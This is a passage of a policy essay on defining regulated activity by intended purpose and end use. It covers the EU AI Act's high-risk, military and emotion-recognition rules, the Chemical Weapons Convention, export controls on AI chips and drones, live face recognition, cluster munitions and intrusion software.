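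Later studies found higher agreement, but their reviewers had an easier task, because approving a plausible classification is easier than producing one. For *ExploreGen* (2024), Herdel and colleagues had a language model propose uses of facial recognition and assign each to one of the Act's risk levels. In nine user studies, 25 AI practitioners rated 94.5% of the classifications as accurate. The Act covers facial recognition in unusual detail, which makes those uses easier to classify. In *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024), Constantinides and colleagues did something similar for AI in phones and wearable devices. Reviewers, including nine people with legal backgrounds, found the classifications more than 85% accurate. These results show that many uses have an obvious classification, but they do not refute the 40% figure.

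The Commission's worked examples should help. Of the 17 for emergency services, eight are high-risk, seven are outside the list and two are exempt. But a provider whose product falls between the transcription program and the one that detects emergencies still has to guess how it would be classified.

### Disclaimers and foreseeable misuse

One objection to a purpose test is that makers can state any purpose they like. In a 2012 precedent from medical law, the Court of Justice considered a system for recording brain activity that its maker, BioSemi, sold for research. A competitor argued that the system needed approval as a medical device because it measured a bodily function and could help diagnose patients. The court held that the system was a medical device only if BioSemi intended it for a medical purpose.

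Under the AI Act, a maker's disclaimer of high-risk use has to match what it says elsewhere about the product. The European Commission considers a line in the terms of service insufficient if the advertisements, examples or overall presentation promote a high-risk use. A company that calls its program a bed planner but shows a doctor discharging patients with it has declared both purposes. This rule works well against careless or greedy makers, because a product is hard to sell without telling customers what it does, but it is less effective when customers can figure out the use for themselves.

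The Act's concept of reasonably foreseeable misuse mostly does not cover that case. Article 3(13) defines such misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so in general it cannot make a system high-risk. Once a system is high-risk, though, its provider must consider such misuse when managing risks. If a triage program learned only from adults, its maker must consider that nurses may use it for children. The maker of a bed planner has no such duty, however likely it is that a crowded ward will use the program to choose whom to send home.

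Legislators could have written a broader rule. Their July 2026 ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent covers both systems intended for this and systems that foreseeably allow it without adequate safeguards. Applying the foreseeability test to Annex III would cover the bed planner, but it would also cover many spreadsheets and office assistants, since people can use almost any analytical tool to rank job applicants. The intended-purpose rule is reasonable for the list as a whole, although a foreseeability test might suit the few uses that can cause deaths.

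### When the customer changes the purpose

Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. If a hospital instructs its staff to use the bed planner for discharge decisions, the hospital must do the work the maker avoided, including the technical documentation and risk assessment.

This closes the legal gap but gives the duties to the party least able to perform them, since the hospital has neither the training data nor the engineers who built the model. The July amendment requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A careful disclaimer therefore keeps the system off the list and also excuses the provider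 from helping the hospital.

It is also unclear how much a customer must do to modify a program's intended purpose. A written hospital protocol probably counts. A nurse who glances at the bed forecasts to decide whom to see next is using the program in a new way, but has not clearly modified its purpose. The Commission is preparing guidelines on Article 25. Until it publishes them, a cautious hospital would forbid uses the manual does not mention, and might lose some helpful ones.

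### Systems sold for everything

A purpose test is harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots because their makers sell them for nearly any task. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. For a provider that sets no limits, the purpose test therefore comes close to testing what the system can do.

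The default gives providers a strong reason to set limits on intended use, which takes little effort. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the service was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Whether such a statement is enough in the EU depends on how the provider otherwise presents the service. A service that invites users to upload their test results and ask about them comes close to having a medical purpose. OpenAI initially did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU.

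The Act more easily covers companies that build on a general-purpose model. A start-up that adapts one into a triage chatbot for hospitals has declared a purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The model's supplier must agree in writing to give the start-up the information and technical access it needs. But a person at home who asks an ordinary chatbot whether to worry about chest pain has no such protection if the provider has consistently excluded medical use. The duties that Article 25 transfers do not help, because the Act does not regulate people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons.

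## Defining by end use and end user

Under the AI Act, the purpose that matters is usually the one the maker declares. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has been in force since 1997 and has 193 member states, it is the purpose intended by whoever makes, keeps or uses a chemical. The Convention defines a toxic chemical broadly, as any substance that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on the body. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and their ingredients are chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the types and quantities must fit those purposes.

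Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine. A government may make a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks, and an army may fuel a rocket with a poisonous liquid because it is not using the poison as a weapon. Police may use tear gas to control riots, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Lawyers call this approach the general purpose criterion.

### Chlorine in a waterworks and in a war

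Chlorine kills bacteria in drinking water. It also damages the lungs, and the German army released more than 150 tonnes of it near Ypres in April 1915. Suppose a town has 100,000 people who each use 150 litres of water a day, and its waterworks adds two milligrams of chlorine to each litre:

100,000 × 150 litres × 2 mg = 30 kg a day

That is about 11 tonnes a year. If the waterworks keeps a month's supply, about 900 kilograms, the amount fits its purpose. A trading company in the same town that held 50 tonnes and had no customers would have to explain why it held that much.

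One of the cylinders becomes a chemical weapon as soon as an officer plans to drop it on a village, although the gas and the cylinder haven't changed. Syria joined the convention in 2013. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, concluded in 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people.

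The quantity test could not have exposed a theft on that scale. A 100-kilogram cylinder is less than 1% of what the town uses in a year, so its loss could easily pass for a leak or a bookkeeping error. The test of type is more useful for other chemicals. Sarin, a nerve agent, has almost no use outside research and protection, so anyone with a barrel of it has a weapon. Several armies stockpiled nitrogen mustard in the Second World War, but it is also the active ingredient in a gel for a rare skin cancer. A few grams in a pharmacy fit that medical purpose, but a tonne would not.

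### Lists and inspections behind the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, but a chemical can be a weapon without being on any of them. Governments use the schedules to work out which factories they must declare, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) use them to decide which sites to inspect.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention contains sarin, mustard agents and other substances with few peaceful uses, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes and can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a lung poison that factories use in very large amounts to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, and inspectors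 can visit if it makes more than 200. Inspectors carry out roughly 240 industrial inspections a year, comparing a plant's equipment and records with what its government has declared.

Chlorine is on none of the schedules. Governments must also declare large factories that make unlisted organic chemicals, but chlorine is inorganic, so a plant that makes nothing else gets no routine inspections. The purpose test therefore covers chlorine in law, but with very little checking, and the OPCW began investigating the Syrian cases only after people had died.

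The broad definition does let the convention cover new poisons. The Novichok nerve agent used in Salisbury, England, in 2018 belonged to a family of chemicals that was on no schedule, but it still counted as a chemical weapon. The members added the family to Schedule 1 in 2020. In 2022, researchers at an American drug-discovery company reported that they had changed their software to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and that it proposed 40,000 candidates in under six hours. Some were known nerve agents and others were new. If somebody made one of the new ones as a poison, the convention would already cover it, though it has no rules for the software.

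People can still disagree about whether a use serves a permitted purpose. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic related to fentanyl, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could argue that this was law enforcement, which the Chemical Weapons Convention permits. In 2021 the convention's members decided, over Russian opposition, that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is not consistent with law enforcement.

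### Catch-all controls, step by step

Export controls use a weaker version of the same idea. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had built part of its weapons programme with ordinary industrial goods that were on no control list. Governments responded with catch-all controls, which cover unlisted items with a dangerous destination. Such controls could apply, for example, to an order for 200 thermal cameras that take only nine images a second and so fall outside the main entry for cameras, if they were going to such a destination.

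1. The company checks the control lists and finds that the cameras need no licence on technical grounds.
2. It compares the buyer and the buyer's plans with the uses and users that the law names, such as missile factories or certain armies.
3. It considers what it knows about this order, and whether officials have sent it a warning.
4. If there is a match, it must apply for a licence or, in the EU, may first have to notify the authorities. Otherwise it can ship the cameras.

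The American weapons rules are the broadest. Sellers need a licence for any product under American jurisdiction, even a bolt or a laptop, if they know the buyer will use it to make chemical or biological weapons. The main military rule for China covers only a published list of goods. It counts the armed forces, the national police and intelligence agencies as military users, along with anyone whose work is meant to support military production or operations.

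A separate rule requires a licence to export slow thermal cameras to any country except Canada if the seller knows that a military user will get them. The definition of military user is again broad. In the French Alps, specialist units of the gendarmerie, a police force that belongs to the armed forces, do much of the mountain rescue work. Under the rule's wording they are military users, even if they want the camera to search for skiers buried by an avalanche.

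In October 2022, BIS added a rule on supercomputers, which it defines as systems that can perform at least 100 million billion 64-bit operations a second, or twice as many 32-bit ones, in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres. Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, the gaming card that the chip entry does not cover, can do about 73.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Roughly 2,700 of them in one hall would make a supercomputer, and a seller who knew the cards were going into such a hall in China would need a licence. The rule tests end use only in a limited sense, because it covers chips going into a supercomputer whether a weather service or a weapons laboratory runs it.

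American law defines knowledge to include awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer knowledge when a seller ignores the facts it has or avoids finding them out. BIS publishes warning signs, such as a buyer who declines the usual installation and training, or one whose business has no obvious need for the product. In an extreme case, a court in The Hague convicted the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes in 2005. He had sold Iraq more than 1,000 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s and said he thought it was for the textile industry, but the court found that he knew it was not.

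Officials can also tell a company directly that it needs a licence, as the American government did with Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Nvidia said the government had cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. These catch-all powers let officials respond to a product within days, but exporters lose the certainty that a published threshold was supposed to give them.

Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, adopted in 2021, works somewhat differently. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if its national authority tells it that the item may be intended for one of three uses:

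- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end use in a country under an arms embargo;
- parts for military goods that someone exported from the EU without permission.

In the EU, an exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend this duty to exporters who only have grounds for suspicion. This leaves the hard judgement to officials, while an American company must decide for itself whether its information legally counts as knowledge. However, the European authority can decide only about the orders it hears of.

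### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until recently, a company that could not lawfully buy a chip could often rent one. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not a controlled export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to subsidiaries of Chinese companies anywhere in the world, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But a Chinese company could still use the same chips in someone else's data centre in Malaysia.

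BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, requires a licence for chips above the existing performance thresholds if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to certain customers. The rule covers entities that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, including those that rent through a middleman. An amount is large if the combined performance exceeds 12 million TPP, or about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. BIS will consider each application on its merits.

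The duty continues after the sale. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts supplying Chinese customers above the threshold, its operator needs a licence. Operators already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. According to Morrison Foerster, the threshold applies across linked data centres, meaning sites that share work and data as one system, and chips are still covered when they are inside a foreign-made server. The firm also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

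In BIS's summary, the rule depends on where the customer is headquartered and how much computing power the data centre supplies. The summary includes no special treatment for hospitals or drug-discovery firms.

| Customer of a data centre outside the United States | Does serving it require a remote-access licence? |
|---|---|
| German hospital | No, however much it rents |
| Chinese hospital that rents 20 H200s to read scans | Not on its own account |
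| Malaysian laboratory of a Chinese drug company, with 1,000 H200s | Yes |
| Chinese online shop that uses 1,000 H200s to recommend products | No, because of an exemption |

The threshold is far above what a hospital needs to read scans. At $3 an hour per chip, 760 H200s cost about $20 million a year. A drug company might come closer to the threshold. Training a protein model as large as ESM3, which used about 10^24 operations, would take 1,000 H200s about five weeks. With 750 chips, just under the threshold, it would take less than two weeks longer. The rule is therefore only a modest obstacle to drug research, and presumably other research, of this size.

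The Chinese hospital could still have a problem if its data centre has larger Chinese customers. BIS sometimes describes the recipient of the computing power as "an entity" and sometimes as "companies". If officials add all the Chinese customers together, the hospital's 20 chips count towards the same total as those of an internet giant. A data centre that wanted to stay below 12 million might then drop its smallest Chinese customers, because they bring in the least money. A hospital in Iraq, Lebanon or Haiti could face the same problem, since these countries are also under American arms embargoes.

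The exemption in the table is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. According to BIS, they "do not pose the same national security threat". That is also true of software that looks for tumours, so it is strange that the summary exempts advertising but not medicine. BIS could reply that biology is harder to exempt because a model that designs medicines might help to design a toxin, as the 2022 experiment with drug-discovery software suggests. That is a good reason to examine protein design closely, but not to treat software that reads hospital scans the same way.

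Recommender systems are also hard to verify because they run on the same chips as chatbots. An operator renting out a thousand chips cannot easily tell from outside which one a customer is training. A company's headquarters are much easier to check, but the company can move them, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it moved from China to Singapore. BIS expects data centres to examine who owns and controls their customers, but the licence requirement, as worded, depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered.

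BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, and it does that reasonably well. However, the rule is a hybrid that combines performance thresholds for chips and for the data centre with a test of the customer's nationality. Actual use matters only for the exemption.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems based on how they are used. The Act does not apply "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses a system exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption covers armies and private contractors alike, whether or not anyone has modified the system. The recitals give two main reasons: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a better framework for rules on lethal force.

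The important word is "exclusively". Recital 24 works through several mixed cases, which the emergency triage program can illustrate:

- An army buys the program for a field hospital that treats only soldiers. The Act does not apply.
- The maker sells the same program to the army and to city hospitals. The maker must comply with the Act, but the army's own use stays outside.
- The army takes a program that was sold to civilian hospitals and uses it for soldiers. Its use is outside the Act, even though the product is not.
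- After a flood, the army's field hospital admits villagers. The recital names humanitarian use as one that brings a military system within the Act, even temporarily.

In the flood case, the army must ensure that the program meets the Act's requirements, unless it already does or an emergency derogation applies. Once the high-risk duties start, that could mean producing training data records that a military supplier never kept. An army that takes the rule seriously might leave the program off until the flood was over, and the nurses would have to rank a hundred patients by hand.

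The villagers have a good claim to the same protection as patients in a city hospital, because a program trained on the injuries of fit young soldiers might badly misjudge an elderly woman with pneumonia. The exclusion's boundary is right for an army that runs a civilian clinic every week, but too demanding for one that does so for a single night. Armies could reduce the problem by buying systems that also meet the civilian rules.

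The opposite worry, which campaign groups raised throughout the negotiations, is that governments will stretch "national security" to cover ordinary policing. The wording gives some protection, since a camera network used to look for both terrorists and shoplifters is not exclusively for national security. But security services have an incentive to say their systems are exclusively for that purpose, and outsiders will rarely have enough information to challenge them.

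### Cargo drones for a relief agency

The flying version of the cargo vehicle is a harder case, because in a war zone other groups often want it besides the agency that orders it. Suppose a European firm makes a drone that carries ten kilograms of food for 25 minutes, too short a flight to fall under the Wassenaar entry. A relief agency orders 40 of them for a besieged town in a country under an EU arms embargo. Nothing about the order suggests a forbidden use, so the firm can ship the drones without a licence. The end-use test is clearly better here than a physical limit, which would have treated the agency and a militia alike.

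American and European officials define "military" differently. American rules, where they apply, depend on both who the buyer is and how it will use the item. Article 4 of the EU rules defines military end use as building an item into military goods, using equipment to make or maintain such goods, or using unfinished products in a factory that makes them. This definition doesn't cover an army that flies the drone as sold.

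| Who uses the unlisted drone, and how | American definition of military use or user | Military end use under Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Relief agency carries food | No | No |
| Army medical corps carries blood | Yes | Probably not |
| Army scouts enemy positions with the drone as sold | Yes | Probably not |
| Workshop supplying the army fits grenade releases | Yes | Probably |

The American definition is too broad when it covers the army's blood deliveries, which save lives and do not change who wins. Article 4 is too narrow on scouting. National laws can go further than Article 4, and the EU's much broader sanctions cover exports to Russia.

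Now suppose the firm learns that a local commander lets aid into the town only if he can keep a quarter of it. The agency still wants every drone for food, but some will very likely end up carrying ammunition. An American seller that knows this may be aware of a "high probability" of military use. Article 4 covers items that "are or may be intended", in whole or in part, for a forbidden use, but it leaves open whose intention counts. The firm must report the order if the commander's intention counts, but not if only the agency's does.

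Refusing the order might keep ten small drones from the commander, but it might also keep food from the town. A licensing officer could instead approve the sale on condition that the agency keeps the drones at its own base, records each flight and reports losses. China's ban on exporting drones for military use doesn't allow for such conditions, because it prohibits the sale once the exporter should know the drones are meant for that use. The conditions depend on the agency being able to refuse armed men who demand the drones, but they let the officer weigh the likely losses against the food.

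### Smuggling

The main argument for end-use controls is that they spare good uses, since a fire brigade can buy a camera that a missile factory cannot. This depends on the seller telling the two buyers apart, which is hard because people who want a controlled item for a forbidden use usually lie about it.

Russia's weapons are the best-documented example. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, examined 27 Russian weapons and communication systems captured or recovered in Ukraine and reported in 2022 that they contained at least 450 kinds of foreign electronic components. Only about 80 of these were subject to specific American export controls, so most were ordinary parts that no list would have stopped. An American catch-all rule had restricted sales of unlisted items to Russian military users since 2014. Russia may have bought some parts before then, but the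 rule plainly did not keep it from getting the rest.

Advanced chips are still smuggled into China, even though they are more expensive and fewer companies make them, which should make them easier to follow. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide mostly because so little is known, and court cases are firmer evidence. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which the smugglers had relabelled with an invented brand name. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre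 company, of passing Nvidia chips on. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had found no sign of this.

Smugglers also evaded the performance thresholds that already applied to these chips, but a customs officer can at least check a chip against a threshold. An honest sale to a Malaysian university and a dishonest one to a front company can have identical paperwork, and the difference may appear only months later, when somebody visits the building and finds no chips. Partly for this reason, officials stopped relying on sellers to spot bad customers in five countries with a high risk of diversion. The November rule required a licence for sales to nearly all customers there, except companies with American headquarters, and those sales carry reporting duties.

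### The cost of checks and the sales that never happen

Honest sellers bear most of the burden. Under the January 2026 policy for sales of H200-class chips to China, applicants must show that the buyer screens its own customers for unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). They must also list remote users in eight countries, including China and Russia, and remote users elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of them. Nvidia can afford these checks for an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but a company that sells three servers to a hospital may not bother to apply.

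Lawful orders can look unattractive for a simple financial reason. Let *m* be the profit on a sale, *F* the largest fine, and *p* the chance that officials later decide the seller should have known about a forbidden use. On money alone, the sale is worth making only if:

*m* > *p* × *F*

The maximum civil fine in the United States is about $375,000 for each violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. A seller who makes a $1,000 profit on a $10,000 drone can therefore accept the sale only if the risk, *p*, is below one in 375. On a $10 million order with a profit of $1 million, the fine is at most $20 million, so the seller can accept a risk of up to one in 20. Actual fines are usually well below the maximum, but the comparison still holds. Sellers refuse small buyers at a level of suspicion they would accept in a large buyer, and most rescue teams and clinics are small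 buyers.

Companies sometimes refuse lawful business while they work out what the rules require. In October 2022 BIS began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving all its Chinese customers until it had worked out which factories the rule covered. In April 2022 the drone maker DJI suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine while it reviewed its legal obligations. The armies kept getting its drones, and the people most likely to lose out were those who relied on ordinary shops, such as farmers and volunteer rescuers.

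The remote-access rule has already made lenders cautious. Banks and funds slowed or paused four loans worth $7.8 billion to Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). Nobody had reported a cancelled loan. The rule targets computing power for companies like these, so its drafters probably wanted some of the delay. But lenders also had reason to doubt how long any official reassurance would last. In May, BIS (2026) said that bona fide data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations did not have to stop their existing activities, but by November some of them had 90 days to get a licence.

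Sellers have less checking to do when the same buyer comes back. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, buys vaccines and medical equipment for clinics in dozens of countries, and a seller that has examined its delivery records once does not need to start again for each order. A village clinic that orders one drone on its own has no such record, even if it would use the drone in the same way.

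## Exceptions for rescue, medicine and research

A village clinic that orders one drone has trouble with sellers partly because the export rules have no clause that lists it as a harmless buyer. Drafters can add one by keeping the rule broad and writing an exception for a stated good use, as in "no vehicles in the park except ambulances". This is logically equivalent to a narrower definition, such as "no vehicles other than ambulances", and Schauer has argued that the choice between the two forms often depends on which words the language happens to have.

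The form of a rule still affects who has to prove what. An official who fines a driver has to show that there was a vehicle in the park, and the driver then usually has to show that it was an ambulance. The form also affects new inventions, which a broad rule covers until someone adds an exception and a narrow definition leaves out until someone extends it.

Drafters can base an exception on purpose, an official's permission or a technical feature. The export note on gaming chips combines purpose with a performance cap, and the AI Act's exemption for minor tasks depends mainly on purpose.

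| Exception | Trigger | Who has to prove it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work for medical or safety reasons | Purpose | The employer, if an inspector asks |
| Scientific research under the AI Act | Purpose | The researcher, if an inspector asks |
| Police search for a missing child by live face recognition | Purpose and authorisation | The police, to a judge or independent authority, normally beforehand |
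| Emergency use of an unassessed high-risk system | Authorisation | The applicant, to a national authority, normally beforehand |
| Shells with a few self-destructing submunitions | Technical features | The manufacturer or the army, from the design |
| Encryption inside a medical product | Purpose of the design | The manufacturer, when it classifies the product |

### Emotion, pain and fatigue

Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators were worried about the imbalance of power, since employees and pupils cannot easily refuse. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, so software that analyses the tone of an article is not covered.

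The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interprets the exception narrowly. Therapeutic use means the use of an approved medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, so a shop cannot rely on the exception to catch staff who steal. An employer may not monitor general stress or look for signs of burnout. It may measure the stress of someone who handles dangerous chemicals, but only if no less intrusive method would work, and it may not use the results in a performance review. Employers do not need approval in advance, but one that gets it wrong risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, so a careful employer would follow the Commission's suggestion to get a written expert opinion first.

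A hospital needs no exception to use a camera and software that estimate pain from the faces of patients who cannot speak, because the Act's recitals treat pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. Neither does a camera that warns an ambulance driver whose eyelids are drooping. If the developer adds an anxiety score to the pain monitor, the software does recognise emotions and would be high-risk. The hospital could probably still use it on patients, since they are neither staff nor pupils, just as the European Commission lets call centres track their customers' anger. To score the nurses as well, the hospital would need the exception, which would not cover a general check on staff stress.

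Fatigue and boredom are harder to separate, because a tired person and a bored one may both stare and blink slowly. The Commission says employers may not measure boredom unless the loss of concentration creates a specific danger. An ambulance driver's loss of concentration does, so the driver's camera is lawful whether it is said to measure fatigue or boredom. In an office, the ban covers a boredom monitor but not a fatigue monitor, even if both rely on the same eyelid measurements, so vendors have an obvious reason to call the product a fatigue monitor.

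### A search for a missing child

Article 5 also bans the use of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a database of faces, for law enforcement in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, for preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and for finding suspects in listed serious crimes.

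Suppose an eight-year-old girl disappears from a city festival, and a witness reports seeing a man leading her towards the railway station. The police want to compare everyone in the station with her school photograph.

1. They check that a national law allows the search. The Act lets member states permit live face recognition but does not itself authorise any police force to use it.
2. They need a finished assessment of how the system affects fundamental rights, including those of passers-by. They must also register the system in a non-public part of an EU database, although in an emergency registration can wait.
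3. They ask a judge or an independent authority for permission for this particular search. They have to show that it is necessary and proportionate, and limit it to a place and a period, such as the station and the next stops on the line until midnight. If the case is too urgent, they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the judge then refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data.
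4. When the software reports a match, two trained people have to confirm it before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law treats this as disproportionate.
5. Afterwards the police notify the data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems.

The check in step 4 matters because even a low error rate produces false alerts in a large crowd. If 40,000 people pass through the station and the software wrongly matches one face in 10,000, officers will get about four false alerts and at most a few true ones. The urgent route in step 3 matters even more. In an American study of murdered abducted children by the Washington State attorney general's office, about three-quarters had died within three hours of being taken. Such murders are rare, but in those cases a search that had to wait for Monday's court session would usually come too late.

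The procedure changes if the girl wandered off from a campsite and nobody suspects a crime. In some countries, such a search is an administrative task rather than law enforcement, so general data protection law applies instead of the ban. The same is true of a charity that looks for missing children on its own initiative, or a private organisation that helps people threatened by a flood. But if the police ask the charity to search on their behalf, it needs authorisation, as they would.

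A charity formally has more freedom than a police force with a judge's permission, but it has little in practice, because EU data protection law generally forbids anyone to identify strangers by their faces without explicit consent or a specific legal basis. The European Commission cites a Dutch supermarket that could not use live face recognition against shoplifters for this reason. A charity could not get consent from everyone in a railway station either.

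Member states have been slow to pass the laws that step 1 requires. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, but Sweden's exception was not due to start until 1 July 2026 (Biometric Update, *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*). In the 17 months between, Swedish police had no lawful way to search for an abducted child by live face recognition. The new law covers a missing person only if the police suspect a crime (Riksdag, *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*), so it does not help them find a lost pensioner with dementia. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) reported that Italy had switched on its own system by October. The Bundestag approved a similar power for Germany's federal police, but too few members were present to make the vote final (Biometric Update, *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal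 police*).

### Emergencies and research

*Derogation from conformity assessment procedure*, Article 46 of the AI Act, allows a national authority to let a supplier put a specific high-risk system on the market before its assessment is finished. The authority may do this "for exceptional reasons", which include public security and the protection of life and health. The permission lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the authority must first conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. In urgent cases, police and civil protection authorities may start using a system and apply for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

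After an earthquake, a hospital might want to use the emergency triage program before the developer has completed the paperwork. If the program only orders the queue and makes no medical judgement, an ordinary hospital has to wait for permission, because it is not a civil protection authority, unless such an authority deploys the program. If the program is a medical device, Article 46 does not apply, and the hospital needs the derogation in the Medical Device Regulation, which lets a national authority allow an unassessed device in the interest of public health or patient safety. Legislators brought that clause into force a year early, in April 2020, so that hospitals could get equipment during the Covid pandemic.

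That precedent suggests that authorities can use such powers quickly when many hospitals need the same thing. Article 46 is untested because the high-risk duties have not started. Its weakness is that staff must know which derogation covers their program before they can apply, and medical triage is hard to distinguish from non-medical triage even when there is no emergency.

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, or to testing and development before a product reaches the market. Psychologists can therefore study how people react to manipulative AI, although Article 5 bans products that manipulate people harmfully. But the exemption for product development does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The European Commission gives the example of a town that recruits volunteers to test live face recognition during a carnival. The town would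 have to comply with the normal rules or use one of the Act's special testing regimes.

One of those regimes would suit a trial of the queue-ordering program in a working emergency department. The developer submits a plan to a national authority. In countries that accept silence as approval, testing can begin if the authority doesn't object within 30 days. The trial can last six months, with one extension. Patients must give informed consent. The Act waives this requirement for some police trials but not for unconscious patients, whereas EU medical device law allows emergency studies to begin without consent. The developer may therefore find it easier to run the trial as a study of a medical device, even though that brings stricter rules later.

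### Cluster munitions that meet five criteria

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions. Some fail to explode and kill farmers and children years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted in 2008, bans these weapons but leaves out any munition that has all five of the following features, reproduced in British law in *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010):

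- it contains fewer than ten submunitions;
- each weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

The same clause of the treaty gives the reason, which is to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the risks of unexploded submunitions. Having few submunitions limits how many duds an attack can leave. The sensor makes the submunitions target a vehicle instead of covering a field. If the self-destruction mechanism fails, the deactivating feature should leave a dud without the power it needs to explode.

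Negotiators had good reason to demand all five together. Israel's M85 submunition had a self-destruction mechanism, and tests suggested that about 1% would fail. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, a study for the aid group Norwegian People's Aid put the failure rate on the ground at around 10%. Members of the CCW were working on a rival text. The draft by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2010) began from a definition with no weight limit, and later versions would have accepted a single safeguard. Supporters of the Convention thought this would legitimize a banned weapon, and the CCW talks failed in 2011.

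This exception is easy to apply because an inspector can count and weigh the submunitions without asking what the army intends to do with them. Germany's SMArt shell and the French-Swedish BONUS shell both qualify. Each carries two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles with their own sensors, and Ukraine has fired both shells. The arms company Rheinmetall, which part-owns the maker of SMArt, quotes the criteria in full in *Convention on cluster munitions*.

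However, the limit of ten applies to each munition, not to each attack. Six guns that fire ten SMArt shells each release 120 submunitions. The treaty also sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum accuracy for the sensor, so a submunition that mistakes a tractor for a tank still qualifies. The American CBU-105 bomb shows that such electronics can fail. It carries 40 warheads, too many for the exception, each with sensors and self-destruction mechanisms. The US military expected fewer than 1% to fail, but Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads in Yemen in 2015.

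The sensor that helps keep a shell outside the ban on cluster munitions also lets it select among the vehicles it finds. So under the UN experts' characterisation of September 2026, a SMArt shell fired to destroy any tank in an area is probably an autonomous weapon.

### Intrusion software

Export officials wrote their best-known exceptions only after the original rule had caused problems. In 2012 researchers found that FinFisher, spyware that a British-German group sold to governments, had been used to target activists from Bahrain. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement responded with an export control on "intrusion software". The definition, as reproduced by the online law and policy forum Just Security, covers software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also take or alter data,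 or change how a program runs so that it follows outside instructions.

Wassenaar members controlled the systems and programs that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control intrusion software itself, since that could have made anyone who carried an infected laptop abroad an exporter. In *Export controls and the implications for security research tools*, Privacy International took some comfort from this after talking to people who had helped negotiate the text, because the main target was the software customers run on their own servers to infect other people's devices.

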